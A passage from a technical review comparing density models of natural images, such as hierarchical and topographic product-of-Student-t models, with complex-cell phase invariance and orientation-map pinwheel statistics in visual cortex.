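| Half-rectified filter | max(0, A cos φ) | A/π | A/2 | π/2 ≈ 1.57 | 0% |
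| One squared filter | A² cos² φ | A²/2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Quadrature pair | A² | A² | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The single squared filter gets the same score as the pair, although its response drops to zero twice in every cycle. The response equals ½A²(1 + cos 2φ), so it varies only at twice the grating's frequency, which F1 does not measure.

Every second-layer unit in the HPoT also has an F1 of exactly zero, whatever its filters and weights. Shifting the grating by half a cycle doesn't change a pool of squared filter outputs, so the response repeats twice per cycle. By this measure, even the second-layer units of an untrained HPoT with random filters are perfect complex cells.

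In *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*, Lian, Almasi and colleagues (2021) object to models such as ISA because they square their filter outputs. Real simple cells have a one-sided response, so a complex cell that draws on them must combine cells of opposite polarity. Squaring builds in this part of the solution, so these models cannot explain how the cortex achieves it.

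Researchers therefore need the phase tuning curve too, which plots the response against phase. For pooled squares, the depth of the remaining ripple has a simple formula. If filter j has weight wⱼ, amplitude Aⱼ and phase φⱼ, the ripple's amplitude divided by the mean response is

F2/F0 = |Σⱼ wⱼAⱼ² e^(2iφⱼ)| / Σⱼ wⱼAⱼ².

For two equally strong filters whose phases differ by δ, this reduces to |cos δ|. It is zero at 90 degrees. At 45 degrees it is 0.71, and the response drops to 17% of its peak twice per cycle, while F1/F0 remains zero.

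### Thresholds, spike counts and contrast

Recorded cells rarely have an F1/F0 ratio of zero. *Binocular Neurons in Parastriate Cortex* reports the ratio for 37 neurons in area 18 of the visual cortex. Simple cells clustered between 1.6 and 2.0, and complex cells between 0.2 and 0.6. *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells* also reports two clusters in primate V1, with a gap at 1.

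The spike threshold could produce some of the gap, which makes the gap weaker evidence for two distinct kinds of cell than it looks. Suppose a cell's membrane potential, measured from rest, follows 1 + cos φ, and the cell fires in proportion to how far the potential exceeds a threshold. The F1/F0 ratio for the membrane potential is 1. The ratio for the spikes is also 1 if the threshold is at rest, but it rises to 1.57 if the threshold is 1 and to 1.79 if the threshold is 1.5. Cells with similar inputs can therefore have very different ratios. In *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex*, a 2024 simulation, the F1/F0 values formed two clusters for spikes but only one for membrane potentials, in agreement with experiments.

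Low spike counts raise F1/F0 in recorded cells but not in noise-free models. A perfectly phase-invariant cell that fires a single spike has a ratio of 2, because that spike has to fall at some phase. With n spikes at random times, the average is roughly 1.77/√n, or 0.56 for 10 spikes and 0.18 for 100.

Some complex cells do become more sensitive to phase when the grating is faint, but this bias makes the effect harder to measure. Yunzab, Cloherty and Ibbotson (2019), in *Comparison of contrast-dependent phase sensitivity in primary visual cortex*, separated the two by simulating cells with the same spike counts as the recorded ones. They counted an increase in F1/F0 as genuine only if it exceeded the 99% limit of the simulation. By that standard, 46 of 105 complex cells in macaques changed with contrast, as did 114 of 365 in cats and 13 of 63 in mice. The differences between species are hard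 to interpret because each species received a different anaesthetic. *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1* reports that the membrane potential of complex cells also becomes more modulated as contrast falls, so the spike threshold cannot be the whole cause.

An HPoT unit cannot behave this way, because lowering the contrast multiplies every squared output by the same factor, which shrinks the phase tuning curve without changing its shape.

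### Tuning curves of the hierarchical PoT

Osindero and colleagues published tuning curves for their HPoT model instead of F1/F0 values. Its first layer had 441 filters for 256-dimensional inputs, making it 1.7 times overcomplete, and its second layer had 441 units.

For each unit, they searched for the grating that produced its strongest response, then varied the phase, orientation or spatial frequency while holding the rest constant. To test position, they moved a small Gabor, since a grating that fills the whole image patch has no location. They scaled every response curve to a peak of 1 and plotted the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles across the 441 units.

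The second-layer units were much less sensitive to phase than the first-layer units and somewhat less sensitive to position. Tuning for orientation and frequency was about equally sharp in both layers.

In the first stage of training, the team held the pooling weights W fixed and each second-layer unit was a single squared filter, which provides a baseline. The flatter curves therefore came from the second stage, which pooled filters with similar locations, orientations and frequencies. Pooling filters at random would also have blurred the orientation tuning.

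Osindero and colleagues called the result "a striking match to the response properties of complex cells", but they judged the match by eye. Their plots of these curves include no recorded cells, and they show only a median and two percentiles, which give little information about how individual units vary. The experiment supports the weaker claim that the typical second-layer unit has the combination of tolerance and selectivity that defines a textbook complex cell.

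### Filter shapes compared with macaque simple cells

For the first layer, the team did compare its results with recordings, using the shapes of simple-cell receptive fields in macaque V1 that Dario Ringach published in 2002. Each field is described by the width and length of its Gabor envelope, both multiplied by its spatial frequency to give sizes in cycles of the stripe pattern. When these two values are plotted against each other, compact fields with one or two stripes lie near the origin, while long fields and fields with many stripes lie further out.

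Ringach found that ICA and sparse coding matched the macaque data poorly, mainly because they produced too few compact fields. Osindero and colleagues fitted Gabor functions to the filters of three single-layer PoTs, one complete and the others 1.7 and 2.4 times overcomplete. Many of the filters had parameters similar to those of the macaque cells, and they judged the overall fit slightly better than the fit Ringach had reported for ICA. They suggested that Ringach's choice of prior might explain part of the difference.

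With their additional filters, the overcomplete models covered locations, orientations and frequencies more evenly than the complete model and included low frequencies that it missed. The drawback was that the filters' shapes also spread further from the origin, away from the compact fields that earlier models had lacked.

The comparison leaves out between 5 and 10% of the filters, which the team removed before plotting because they looked like noise or checkerboards and did not fit a Gabor function. The team wrote that the role of these filters in the density was unclear. The omission is fairly small for a claim about simple cells, but interpreting every unit of the model still requires accounting for them.

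### Does the second layer change the first?

The HPoT's filters looked much the same after the pooling weights were free to change. Köster and Hyvärinen (2009), in *A Two-Layer Model of Natural Stimuli Estimated with Score Matching*, viewed the interaction between layers differently. Their model also squares the filter outputs and pools them with non-negative weights, but its log-density is a sum of terms −√(z + 1), where z is a pooled output. Each layer had 120 units, and they trained the model on 20,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, reduced to 120 dimensions.

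They first trained the filters alone. In one run they then froze the filters and learned only the pooling weights, and in the other they trained both layers together. Learning the pooling weights alone reduced sensitivity to phase, but training both layers reduced it much further. Among the most phase-invariant tenth of units, the response varied by 40% over a cycle with frozen filters and was almost flat with joint training. Tuning for position, orientation and frequency broadened only slightly.

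Köster and Hyvärinen described the disagreement with the HPoT results as the most surprising difference between the two models. The findings are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because Osindero and colleagues looked at the shapes of the filters, whereas Köster and Hyvärinen measured the phase tuning of the pools. If a pool has two equally strong filters and its response dips to 60% of its peak, the filters' phases are about 76 degrees apart by the formula for F2/F0. Moving each filter's stripes by 7 degrees, a fiftieth of a cycle, would make the response flat, but the change would be too small to see in a picture of the filters. The models also differ in their training method, cost function and number of filters, so this explanation remains untested.

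In *Is Early Vision Optimized for Extracting Higher-order Dependencies?*, Karklin and Lewicki trained a two-layer model in which second-layer variables set the variances of the first-layer coefficients. They compared its first-layer filters with those learned by ordinary sparse coding on the same 20 by 20 patches. Sparse coding produced mostly small, high-frequency filters with one dark and one bright side. The hierarchical model's filters covered a wider range of scales and had more evenly spread phases, which is closer to what physiologists find in simple cells.

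Much of this difference may come from preprocessing. Karklin and Lewicki did not first whiten their images (equalise the variance in all directions). They noted that the new patterns resembled those that ICA and sparse coding learn from whitened images, and suggested that the second layer was doing a similar rescaling. Osindero and colleagues had whitened their patches, so their second layer had less rescaling to do.

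Köster and Hyvärinen's other experiments show how much their complex cells depend on choices in the model. They normally held the sum of each unit's pooling weights constant. When they held the sum of squared weights constant instead, the second-layer units split into two groups. Units in one group pooled very few filters, while those in the other pooled many and lost some of their selectivity for position.

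Removing the restriction to non-negative weights had a larger effect. With one cost function, some units computed the product of two Gabor filters and looked nothing like complex cells. With another, a unit had one or a few strong positive inputs and many weak negative ones, which Köster and Hyvärinen compared to inhibition from the surround. They kept the non-negative version partly because it matched the cortex best, so its match to complex cells is not an independent prediction.

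### Units that encode a covariance

Karklin and Lewicki's next model made use of negative weights. It assumes that a whitened patch x comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a covariance matrix C that depends on the activities yⱼ of the second-layer units:

log C = Σⱼ yⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖ bₖbₖᵀ.

Here log is the matrix logarithm, each bₖ is a direction in image space, and the weights wⱼₖ can be positive or negative. When every unit is inactive, C is the identity matrix, which describes whitened images in general. An active unit stretches the distribution along directions with positive weights and squeezes it along those with negative weights. A sparse prior keeps most units near zero, and the response to a patch is the most probable set of activities given that patch.

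Such a unit describes a family of images rather than one pattern. Two patches from the same stretch of bark or grass may differ at every pixel but have the same covariance, so they can produce similar responses.

A small example shows how suppression arises. Let one unit have weights of +1 on a quadrature pair of vertical filters and −1 on a quadrature pair of horizontal ones, with all four filters orthonormal. Write E_v and E_h for the summed squared outputs of the two pairs. If the prior on y is ignored, the log-density of the patch is

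−½(E_v e^(−y) + E_h e^y) + constant,

which is highest at y = ½ ln(E_v/E_h). A vertical grating that gives E_v = 16 and E_h = 1 produces a response of 1.39. A faint horizontal grating laid over it, which raises E_h to 4, cuts the response to 0.69. The phase of neither grating matters, since each pair's summed square is constant across phase.

Complex cells respond less to a grating when a second grating at another orientation covers it, and the energy model of complex cells does not account for this suppression. The covariance model reproduced it after training on natural images. Its units' responses also depended on the orientation of the surrounding pattern, and the units combined excitatory and suppressive filters, as some recorded cells do. The HPoT has no suppressive filters, but in both models shifting a grating by half a cycle cannot change the response, so F1 is zero. In the covariance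 model, this is because a zero-mean Gaussian gives an image and its negative the same density.

### Two parallel populations

In all these models, the units that resemble complex cells form a layer above the ones that resemble simple cells. Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2009), in *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation*, proposed a different arrangement. Their model builds each video frame from a set of visual elements:

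frame = Σᵢ sᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ + noise.

The identity variable sᵢ is 1 if element i is present and 0 if absent. The attribute variables aᵢⱼ determine what the element looks like by mixing its basis functions bᵢⱼ. The model assumes that elements tend to persist from frame to frame and that their appearance changes smoothly.

The training data were videos from a camera on the head of a cat exploring outdoors. Berkes and his co-authors started with 30 identity variables, each with six attributes, and training pruned the unneeded attributes. Most identity variables kept two to four. The basis functions for each identity variable resembled Gabor functions with similar positions, orientations and frequencies but different phases.

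When a grating drifted across the patch, the probability that the matching element was present quickly rose to nearly 1 and stayed there, while its attributes oscillated. F1/F0 was at most 0.28 for the identity variables and at least 1.45 for the surviving attribute variables. Both groups fell within the range of V1 cells, but their values were less spread out.

The model's form again partly explains this result. The formula for the identity variables includes a quadratic term, like the one in the energy model of complex cells, and a term that divides by other activity. Training determined how many basis functions each group had and what they looked like.

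One control experiment shows how coarse the F1/F0 test is. The team shuffled the video frames, which destroyed their continuity in time, and retrained the model. The model fit the data less well, its filters looked less like Gabor functions, and the filters within a group no longer matched well in frequency. But F1/F0 still classified every identity variable as complex (maximum 0.63) and every attribute variable as simple (minimum 1.34).

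A more demanding comparison used pairs of simple cells that other physiologists had recorded from the same electrode in cat cortex. The two cells in a pair had closely matched orientations, slightly less well matched frequencies, and unrelated phases. Attribute variables in the same element showed the same pattern when the model learned from unshuffled video.

Berkes and colleagues interpret complex cells as signalling that a feature is present and simple cells as representing its current appearance. In this interpretation, neither population is an intermediate stage in computing the other's responses. It predicts that artificially exciting a complex cell would activate the simple cells that represent the same feature, whereas a purely feedforward version of the energy model predicts that it would not.

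Anatomy does not settle whether complex cells fit a strict hierarchy. Lian and colleagues report that some complex cells receive input directly from the thalamus, the relay between the eye and the cortex, which a strict hierarchy would not predict. Other studies found that most complex cells do not receive this direct input.

### Complex cells vary

All the models so far are meant to match a textbook complex cell, but many recorded cells differ from it. Almasi, Cloherty and colleagues (2019), in *How cells in primary visual cortex combine filters*, fitted models with several filters to neurons in cat V1. Some cells matched the energy model of complex cells. More generally, a cell was selective for the features its filters shared and invariant to those that differed between them.

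A model can produce a range of phase invariance if its simple cells are one-sided. For a pool of equally strong half-rectified filters, F1/F0 is π/2 times the length of the average of the arrows that represent their phases:

| Phases in the pool | F1/F0 |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.57 |
| 0°, 90° | 1.11 |
| 0°, 90°, 180° | 0.52 |
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 0 |

A unit that sums two half-rectified filters a quarter of a cycle apart in phase is still classified as a simple cell. With three filters it becomes a complex cell with a typical amount of modulation, and only with all four does its response have no component at the grating's temporal frequency.

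Lian and colleagues built a circuit model, not a density model, with one-sided units of this kind. It has a layer representing the thalamus and, above it, 100 simple cells and 100 complex cells. The simple cells learned from photographs through a version of sparse coding. The complex cells then learned from two minutes of video which simple cells to pool, using activity averaged over 15 consecutive frames. The learning rule for the complex cells strengthens a connection when the simple cell is active and the complex cell's response exceeds a sliding threshold.

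With that rule alone, the complex cells became near copies of one another, and 90 of the 100 simple cells had no strong connection to any of them. Dividing each complex cell's response by the activity of the whole population made the cells compete, which produced a more varied set. One unit was almost perfectly phase invariant, with an F1/F0 of 0.086. Another pooled two orientations and was invariant over only part of the phase cycle. A third responded to all orientations but remained sensitive to phase.

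Lian and colleagues compared these units with a later, fuller account of the cat recordings from Almasi's group. The histograms of the range of orientations a cell tolerates overlapped by 88.7%. Those for phase overlapped by only 60.4%, because too many model units tolerated a range of about 150 degrees. The frequency histograms overlapped by 93.6%, but they had rescaled the model's frequencies to match the data. They had also tried three strengths of competition and kept the one whose F1/F0 and orientation bandwidths best resembled earlier recordings. The results show that one learning rule can produce varied complex cells, but the model fits the recordings least well on phase tolerance, which is their defining property.

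The choice of what to pool can affect a model's mix of simple and complex cells as much as the images do. In *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity*, Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer network that passes on the largest response in each pool instead of a sum of squares. About half of the second-layer units were complex when a pool contained copies of one filter at neighbouring positions, because shifted copies respond to different phases of the grating. None were complex when a pool contained different filters at the same position. Combining both kinds of pooling gave mostly phase-invariant units.

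The newest measurements start from natural images instead of gratings. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of neurons in awake mice viewing 5,100 natural images and trained a neural network to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used the network to design 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while producing at least 85% of the strongest predicted response. When they showed such images to eight of the mice while recording 500 of the neurons, the average response was 75% of the response to the single best image, somewhat below the prediction but still strong.

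The differences between a neuron's 20 images show which image changes have little effect on its response. For a simulated simple cell the images are nearly identical, and for a simulated complex cell they are Gabor patches with different phases. Ding and colleagues turned this into an index that is 0 for an ideal simple cell and 1 for an ideal complex cell. Across 10,228 neurons the index varied continuously, without separate clusters, and only a small subset of the neurons behaved like classic complex cells. This result does not directly contradict the two clusters in F1/F0, because the index measures differences between images and F1/F0 measures modulation by a grating. Mouse cortex may also differ from that of cats and monkeys.

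The study also used a separate dataset that combines neurons' responses with a map of synapses. In that dataset, neurons in the upper layers of mouse V1 tended to be more invariant than the neurons that supplied their input. This favours at least a partial hierarchy, although it does not rule out the parallel arrangement that Berkes and colleagues proposed.

Many of the mouse neurons had a two-part receptive field. One part had to contain a fixed pattern, usually of low spatial frequency, while the other could contain any crop from a particular finer texture. Ding and colleagues suggest that these neurons help detect object boundaries. A uniform grating covers both parts with the same stripes, so a phase tuning curve would not reveal this division.

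## Learned maps compared with cortical maps

A topographic PoT fixes which positions on a grid share a pool, and training tends to place filters next to each other when they respond to the same patches. Researchers can compare the resulting map of filters with a map of V1. For density models, they have mostly done this by eye, although neuroscientists now describe cortical maps quantitatively, which allows stricter tests.

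### Maps from topographic models

Osindero and colleagues trained a topographic PoT on patches of 25 by 25 pixels, which they whitened and reduced to 256 dimensions. The model was 1.7 times overcomplete, so its filters formed a grid of about 21 by 21. Each pool covered a 3 by 3 block of filters, and opposite edges of the grid joined to form a torus.

In the trained map, preferred orientation, frequency and location changed gradually from one filter to the next, while phase seemed random. The orientation map contained pinwheels, and low-frequency filters gathered in a single cluster roughly aligned with one of them. Adjacent filters covered nearby parts of the patch, but location did not progress steadily from one side of the patch to the other across the whole grid. The team attributed this to the model's small size and to the grid's joined edges, which make it a torus. Because a torus has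 no edges and the square patch does, location cannot vary smoothly over the whole grid unless some parts of the patch appear more than once.

The team concluded all this from looking at a picture of the filters, "by simple inspection". In his thesis, Osindero made the maps easier to see by fitting a Gabor function to each filter and colouring the grid by the fitted values, but he still compared the maps with cortex by eye.

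Osindero also varied the size of the pools, from the four nearest neighbours up to a 9 by 9 block. With larger pools, similar orientations extended over longer distances and the map of location became smoother. The frequency map hardly changed, though he conceded that this meant little because most maps had only one low-frequency cluster. With more filters, up to 3.1 times overcomplete, the maps showed more pinwheels and low-frequency clusters, but their general look did not change.

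Osindero also measured ocular dominance, a filter's preference for one eye. He cut pairs of slightly shifted patches from single photographs to imitate the views of the left and right eye, then scored each filter as the sum of its absolute weights for the left eye minus the same sum for the right. Filters that preferred the same eye tended to cluster, and left-eye and right-eye clusters alternated, but the pattern was weaker and more broken up than in cortex. Osindero speculated that larger models and real stereo photographs might sharpen it.

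Topographic ICA had already produced similar maps. Hyvärinen describes a 2001 paper with Hoyer that used a simplified version of the method to model V1's simple cells, complex cells and spatial layout. Osindero and colleagues called those results very similar to their own. The two methods share an objective in the complete case, so only Osindero and colleagues' overcomplete run adds much to the earlier evidence.

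### Measuring an orientation map

Many smooth maps contain pinwheels, so finding them in a learned map is weak evidence that it resembles a cortical map. Comparing the number and spacing of pinwheels in the two maps is a stricter test.

Column spacing, written Λ, is the average distance between regions that prefer the same orientation. Pinwheel density is the number of pinwheels in an area of Λ². If a map has ρ̂ pinwheels per square millimetre, its density is

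ρ = ρ̂Λ².

Multiplying by Λ² removes the units, so the measure can compare a ferret with a cat, or a cortex with a grid of filters.

A program can find pinwheels by going around each 2 by 2 square of the map and adding up the changes in preferred orientation, using the smaller of the two possible rotations at each step. If the four corners prefer 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, every step adds 45 degrees and the total is 180, so the square contains a pinwheel. If they prefer 0, 10, 20 and 10 degrees, the changes add up to zero and there is no pinwheel. *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) uses this method for preferred directions of motion, which span 360 degrees.

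Such a program can easily count false pinwheels in a noisy map. If the four orientations were independent and random, one square in three would pass the test. Researchers therefore smooth a map before counting, but smoothing a random layout also produces a continuous map with pinwheels. To show that the order is real, they also need evidence that neighbouring orientations are similar before smoothing.

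Other measures describe this local agreement. Boutin and colleagues use the local homogeneity index, which for each point of the map can be written

LHI = |Σⱼ wⱼ e^(2iθⱼ)| / Σⱼ wⱼ.

Here θⱼ is the preferred orientation of a neighbouring unit, and the weight wⱼ shrinks with distance. Doubling the angle makes 0 and 180 degrees count as the same orientation. The index is 1 if all the neighbours have the same preferred orientation. Two equally weighted neighbours that prefer 0 and 20 degrees give 0.94, and four that prefer 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees give zero. Low values therefore mark pinwheels and other abrupt changes in orientation.

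### What a pinwheel density near π shows

In 2010, Kaschube and colleagues reported that tree shrews, galagos and ferrets have nearly identical pinwheel densities. According to *Coordinated Optimization of Visual Cortical Maps (I) Symmetry-based Analysis*, the average was statistically indistinguishable from π, about 3.14, to within 2%. Other measurements also agreed across the three species, including the distances between neighbouring pinwheels and how much the number of pinwheels varied between regions. *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture of the Visual Cortex* calls this shared layout the "common design" and adds the cat as a fourth species. The paper argues that the layout probably evolved more than once, because these animals' lineages separated early in the evolution of placental mammals.

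A density of π does not by itself point to a particular mechanism, because one kind of random map has the same density. Suppose a map is the sum of many waves with random directions and phases. If k is the spatial frequency of a wave, and Λ is the wavelength at the mean frequency, the expected density is

ρ = π · (mean of k²) / (mean of k)².

If all the waves have the same wavelength, the fraction equals 1 and the density is exactly π. The density rises to 3.27 if the standard deviation of their frequencies is 20% of the mean, and to 3.64 if it is 40%. A random map can therefore have a density close to π if its pattern repeats at a sufficiently regular scale.

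The other measurements are harder to match. *Coordinated Optimization of Visual Cortical Maps* reports that the full set of layout statistics differs from that of random maps. Relatively simple models of self-organization can reproduce all of these statistics if long-range interactions between neurons dominate. Many other models fail. In some, pinwheels with opposite rotation meet and cancel out during development, leaving too few. In others, the pinwheels settle into a regular lattice, unlike the irregular pattern in cortex.

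Researchers still disagree about how universal the density is. Meng, Tanaka and Poon conjectured that it increases with body and brain size. Keil, Kaschube and colleagues (2012) replied in *Response to comment on "Universality in the evolution of orientation columns"* that their data showed no such trend over a 40-fold range of body sizes.

Pinwheel density is further from π in the tammar wallaby, a marsupial. *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* reports a mean density of 2.62 in the wallaby, with a standard deviation of 0.40 over six measurements, compared with 3.09 in the cat. If the six measurements are independent, the standard error is about 0.16 and π is roughly three standard errors above the wallaby mean. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though six measurements are few. The wallaby's orientation map still resembles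 the cat's, but its columns are 1.43 mm apart, compared with 1.10 mm in the cat.

### How density models score

Neither Osindero's thesis nor the later paper with Welling and Hinton gives a column spacing or pinwheel density for the trained maps. The claim that these maps match cortex therefore applies to the presence of pinwheels, smoothly varying orientation and scattered phase, but not to the layout statistics that Kaschube and colleagues measured.

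Maps this small could not support a precise comparison anyway. If the columns on a grid of 21 by 21 filters were 10 filters apart, the grid would have an area of 4.4 Λ², and a density of π would mean about 14 pinwheels. On a torus, clockwise and anticlockwise pinwheels must be equal in number, so the total changes by two at a time. Twelve pinwheels would give a density of 2.7, 14 would give 3.2 and 16 would give 3.6. Adding or removing one pair would therefore change the density by about as much as the difference between wallabies and cats.

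Column spacing is no better as a test. Osindero's experiments show that pool size, which the researcher chooses, affects the spacing. Distance on the grid also has no natural conversion into millimetres of cortex.

The sparse coding network of Boutin and colleagues comes closest to a quantitative test. The homogeneity index of its maps was high in smooth regions and low where preferred orientation changed abruptly. In networks that pooled over both positions and a two-dimensional grid of filters, and had at least 64 first-layer filters, units near pinwheels were more broadly tuned for orientation than units in smooth regions. Physiologists have found the same relationship in cortex, although not in every study. This match is stronger evidence than the presence of pinwheels because the network's objective does not include tuning width.

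Their result on pinwheel density is harder to interpret. They compared networks with 36 to 121 first-layer filters and reported that neither the number of pinwheels nor the number per unit of area depended on network size. Both can be true only if the unit of area grows with the grid. Larger networks would then have wider columns, measured in filters, rather than more columns. Across species, however, column spacing stays within a fairly narrow range, so a larger V1 has room for more columns.

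### The grid is built in

Topographic models form a map only because their designers give them a grid. The HPoT has the same filters and the same kind of pools but no grid, and it produces no map. If the filters in a trained topographic model swap places and each pool keeps its original members, the map is scrambled but every image has exactly the same density as before. The pools then draw on filters scattered all over the grid. Maximum likelihood leads to the orderly arrangement only because the topographic PoT requires each pool to draw on adjacent positions.

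Adding a grid cannot raise the best likelihood the model can reach, because a topographic PoT is an HPoT with fixed pooling weights, and an HPoT with the same number of units and free weights could always do at least as well. Osindero and colleagues give other reasons for the grid: it makes the filters easier to display and to compare with cortex, and it restricts the model in a way that may help it generalise from limited data.

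But the grid does not determine which properties vary smoothly across it. Training could have grouped filters by phase, or by location alone, but the statistics of photographs led it to group filters with similar location, orientation and frequency. The HPoT grouped filters by the same three properties when it learned its pools without a grid, which supports this explanation.

The grid does not force pinwheels to appear either. Preferred orientation could turn steadily through 180 degrees from left to right and stay constant from top to bottom. This striped map would be smooth everywhere, fit a torus and have no pinwheels. But pools that extend in both directions also have to accommodate location and frequency, and the trained maps have pinwheels rather than stripes.

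Scattered phase is also informative, because a model can get orientation right and phase wrong. When Boutin and colleagues pooled only over different filters at the same position, neighbouring filters came to share both orientation and phase, but physiologists do not find shared phase between neighbours in V1. When the network also pooled over positions, the phase map disappeared and the orientation map remained.

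Topography can also come from statistics other than correlated squares. Hyvärinen lists a 2003 paper with Hurri that modeled natural video using temporal coherence, the tendency of responses to persist from one frame to the next. One layer of the model learned simple-cell receptive fields, and the other learned something similar to complex-cell pooling and cortical topography. He also lists a 2013 method that orders components by their linear correlations.

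### Species without orientation maps

Mice, rats and squirrels have complex cells but no orientation map, so a theory in which complex cells depend on a map would be wrong for a large group of mammals. Density models avoid this problem, since the HPoT has units like complex cells without any spatial layout. These models do not explain why cats evolved a map and squirrels did not.

Boutin and colleagues tried to explain the difference by changing only the pooling. Their networks pooled over neighbouring positions in the image, neighbouring filters, or both. They arranged the filters either on a ring or on a two-dimensional grid with joined edges.

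| What the network pools | Orientation map | Phase map | Complex units in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | No | No | Up to 60% |
| Filters on a grid | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Positions and filters on a ring | Yes | No | Up to 100% |
| Positions and filters on a grid | Yes | No | Many in small networks, fewer in large ones |

In this scheme, a rodent's cortex pools over positions only, while a cat's or a monkey's also pools over filters, so rodents should have a smaller share of complex cells. Evidence from mice supports this prediction, as does evidence from rabbits, which belong with rodents to the wider group Glires. Squirrels are an exception, with a share comparable to that of other mammals. The scheme also doesn't explain why species would pool differently.

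The orientation map disappeared when the team removed the feedback from the second layer to the first. So in this network, as in the topographic PoT, the order in the first layer depends on how the second layer uses the first.

The contrast between species with and without maps is less sharp than it once seemed. Yu, Doiron and Huang (2019), in *Emergence of 'columnette' orientation map in mouse visual cortex*, modelled the weak clustering by orientation in mouse V1 with a network of spiking neurons. Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025), in *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, found clusters of neurons that prefer the eye on their own side of the head. The clusters begin in layer 4, the main input layer, and extend into the layers above and below. A mouse can therefore have something like columns for one property but no clear columns for another.

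### Wiring, growth and the doubt about function

The topographic PoT assumes local pools, and wiring length is an obvious possible justification. Connections take up space and use energy. If neurons with similar preferences connect more to one another than to other neurons, placing them close together shortens the total length of the connections.

Weigand and Cuntz (2018), in *Optimal wiring imposes fixed cortical hypercolumn sizes*, use this idea to explain the constant pinwheel density. From published data on several species, they estimate about 30,000 neurons per pinwheel. At a density of π, an area of Λ² would then always contain roughly 94,000 neurons. Where neurons are more densely packed, these fit into a smaller area, so the columns are closer together. They also estimate that a species needs room for at least 300 pinwheels to have such columns, which is about 9 million neurons.

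That threshold would explain why small rodents lack maps, but larger rodents are harder to explain. Keil and colleagues found that the scattered layout in Glires seems not to depend on size, and concluded that body and brain size constrain but do not determine how visual circuits evolve. Both positions can hold if V1 in every Glires species examined so far is below the threshold. An animal above the threshold without a map would be evidence against the wiring account.

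SUNY Optometry's *How brains form visual maps* describes another theory, in which cortical maps differ between species because their eyes sample visual space at different densities. As sampling density increases during evolution, cortex receives more inputs for each point in the visual field and has to fit them into a larger area. In this theory, the pinwheel pattern results from how cortex accommodates these inputs.

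Sadeh and Rotter (2013), in *Statistics and geometry of orientation selectivity in primary visual cortex*, likewise begin with connections from the thalamus. In their model, these connections arrive in clusters whose geometry is enough to produce orientation maps that closely resemble those of cats and monkeys. The same geometry links the orientation map to the ocular dominance pattern without extra assumptions. Close resemblance is again weaker evidence than matching the layout statistics. *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture of the Visual Cortex* tested a related class of models, in which cortex inherits its map from random feedforward wiring, and concluded that generic versions could not explain the common design.

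None of these accounts requires the cortex to learn a map from natural images. This is an advantage in explaining ferret maps, because activity before the eyes open already partly predicts the adult map. A density model could still explain why such a layout is useful once the eyes are open, or why evolution favoured it, but training a model on photographs does not test a claim about adaptation over generations.

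The map may also have no function. *On the dynamics of cortical development* recounts the doubts of Horton and Adams, who pointed out that species with little columnar order have no apparent deficit in vision. Other researchers have proposed that maps ensure even coverage of all orientations across the visual field, or that pinwheels help cortex extract contours. The density models give some support to Horton and Adams. Moving the filters without changing their connections doesn't affect their responses, so a map can help only through something the density leaves out, such as shorter wiring or easier development. Shorter wiring would benefit the animal even if it made no difference to what the animal could see.

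### Maps from networks that do not estimate a density

A model can develop an orientation map without density estimation. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*, obtained one from a deep network trained with a different objective. They took ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and gave every unit in its convolutional layers a fixed position on a simulated sheet of cortex. Units that cover nearby parts of the image were placed near one another, so the network had retinotopy from the start.

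Margalit and colleagues trained the network to minimise the sum of a contrastive loss and a spatial loss, with the spatial loss weighted by 0.25 in every layer. The contrastive loss makes the network produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. The spatial loss encourages nearby units to have more strongly correlated responses than distant ones.

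The researchers compared the fourth convolutional layer with macaque V1. Their smoothness score measures how much more similar preferred orientations are between nearby units than between distant ones. The controls included two self-organizing maps, an older type of model in which each input pulls the best-matching unit and its neighbours on a grid towards itself. One used hand-chosen features, and the other organized the outputs of a deep network. The ranges in the table cover runs from different random starts.

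| Map | Smoothness of orientation | Pinwheel density |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 0.68 | about 3.1 |
| Network with spatial loss | 0.64–0.83 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Network without spatial loss | 0.28–0.39 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Untrained network | 0.03–0.04 | 0 |
| Self-organizing map, hand-chosen features | 0.92 | 3.7–4.5 |
| Self-organizing map, deep-network features | 0.81–0.86 | None detected |

Only the network with the spatial loss had a smoothness range that included the macaque's value, but the network's pinwheel density was about a quarter to a third too low. The self-organizing map with hand-chosen features had too high a pinwheel density, and its orientation map was too smooth. Neither score is sufficient alone. For example, the deep-network version of the self-organizing map was very smooth but had no detectable pinwheels.

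The smoothness match is partly the result of fitting, because Margalit and colleagues chose the weight of the spatial loss by comparing models with neural data. They also note that pinwheel density can depend on the network's architecture. Adding the spatial loss made the layout more like cortex, but individual units' orientation tuning became less realistic. Between 20 and 31% of units in the topographic network were sharply tuned for orientation, compared with 35 to 50% in the network without the loss and 45% of macaque neurons.

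The network also had short connections between its layers, although no term in the loss directly rewarded them. This supports a link between maps and wiring. But like the topographic PoT, the network needed an explicit spatial rule, because the contrastive objective produced little of the map without the spatial loss.

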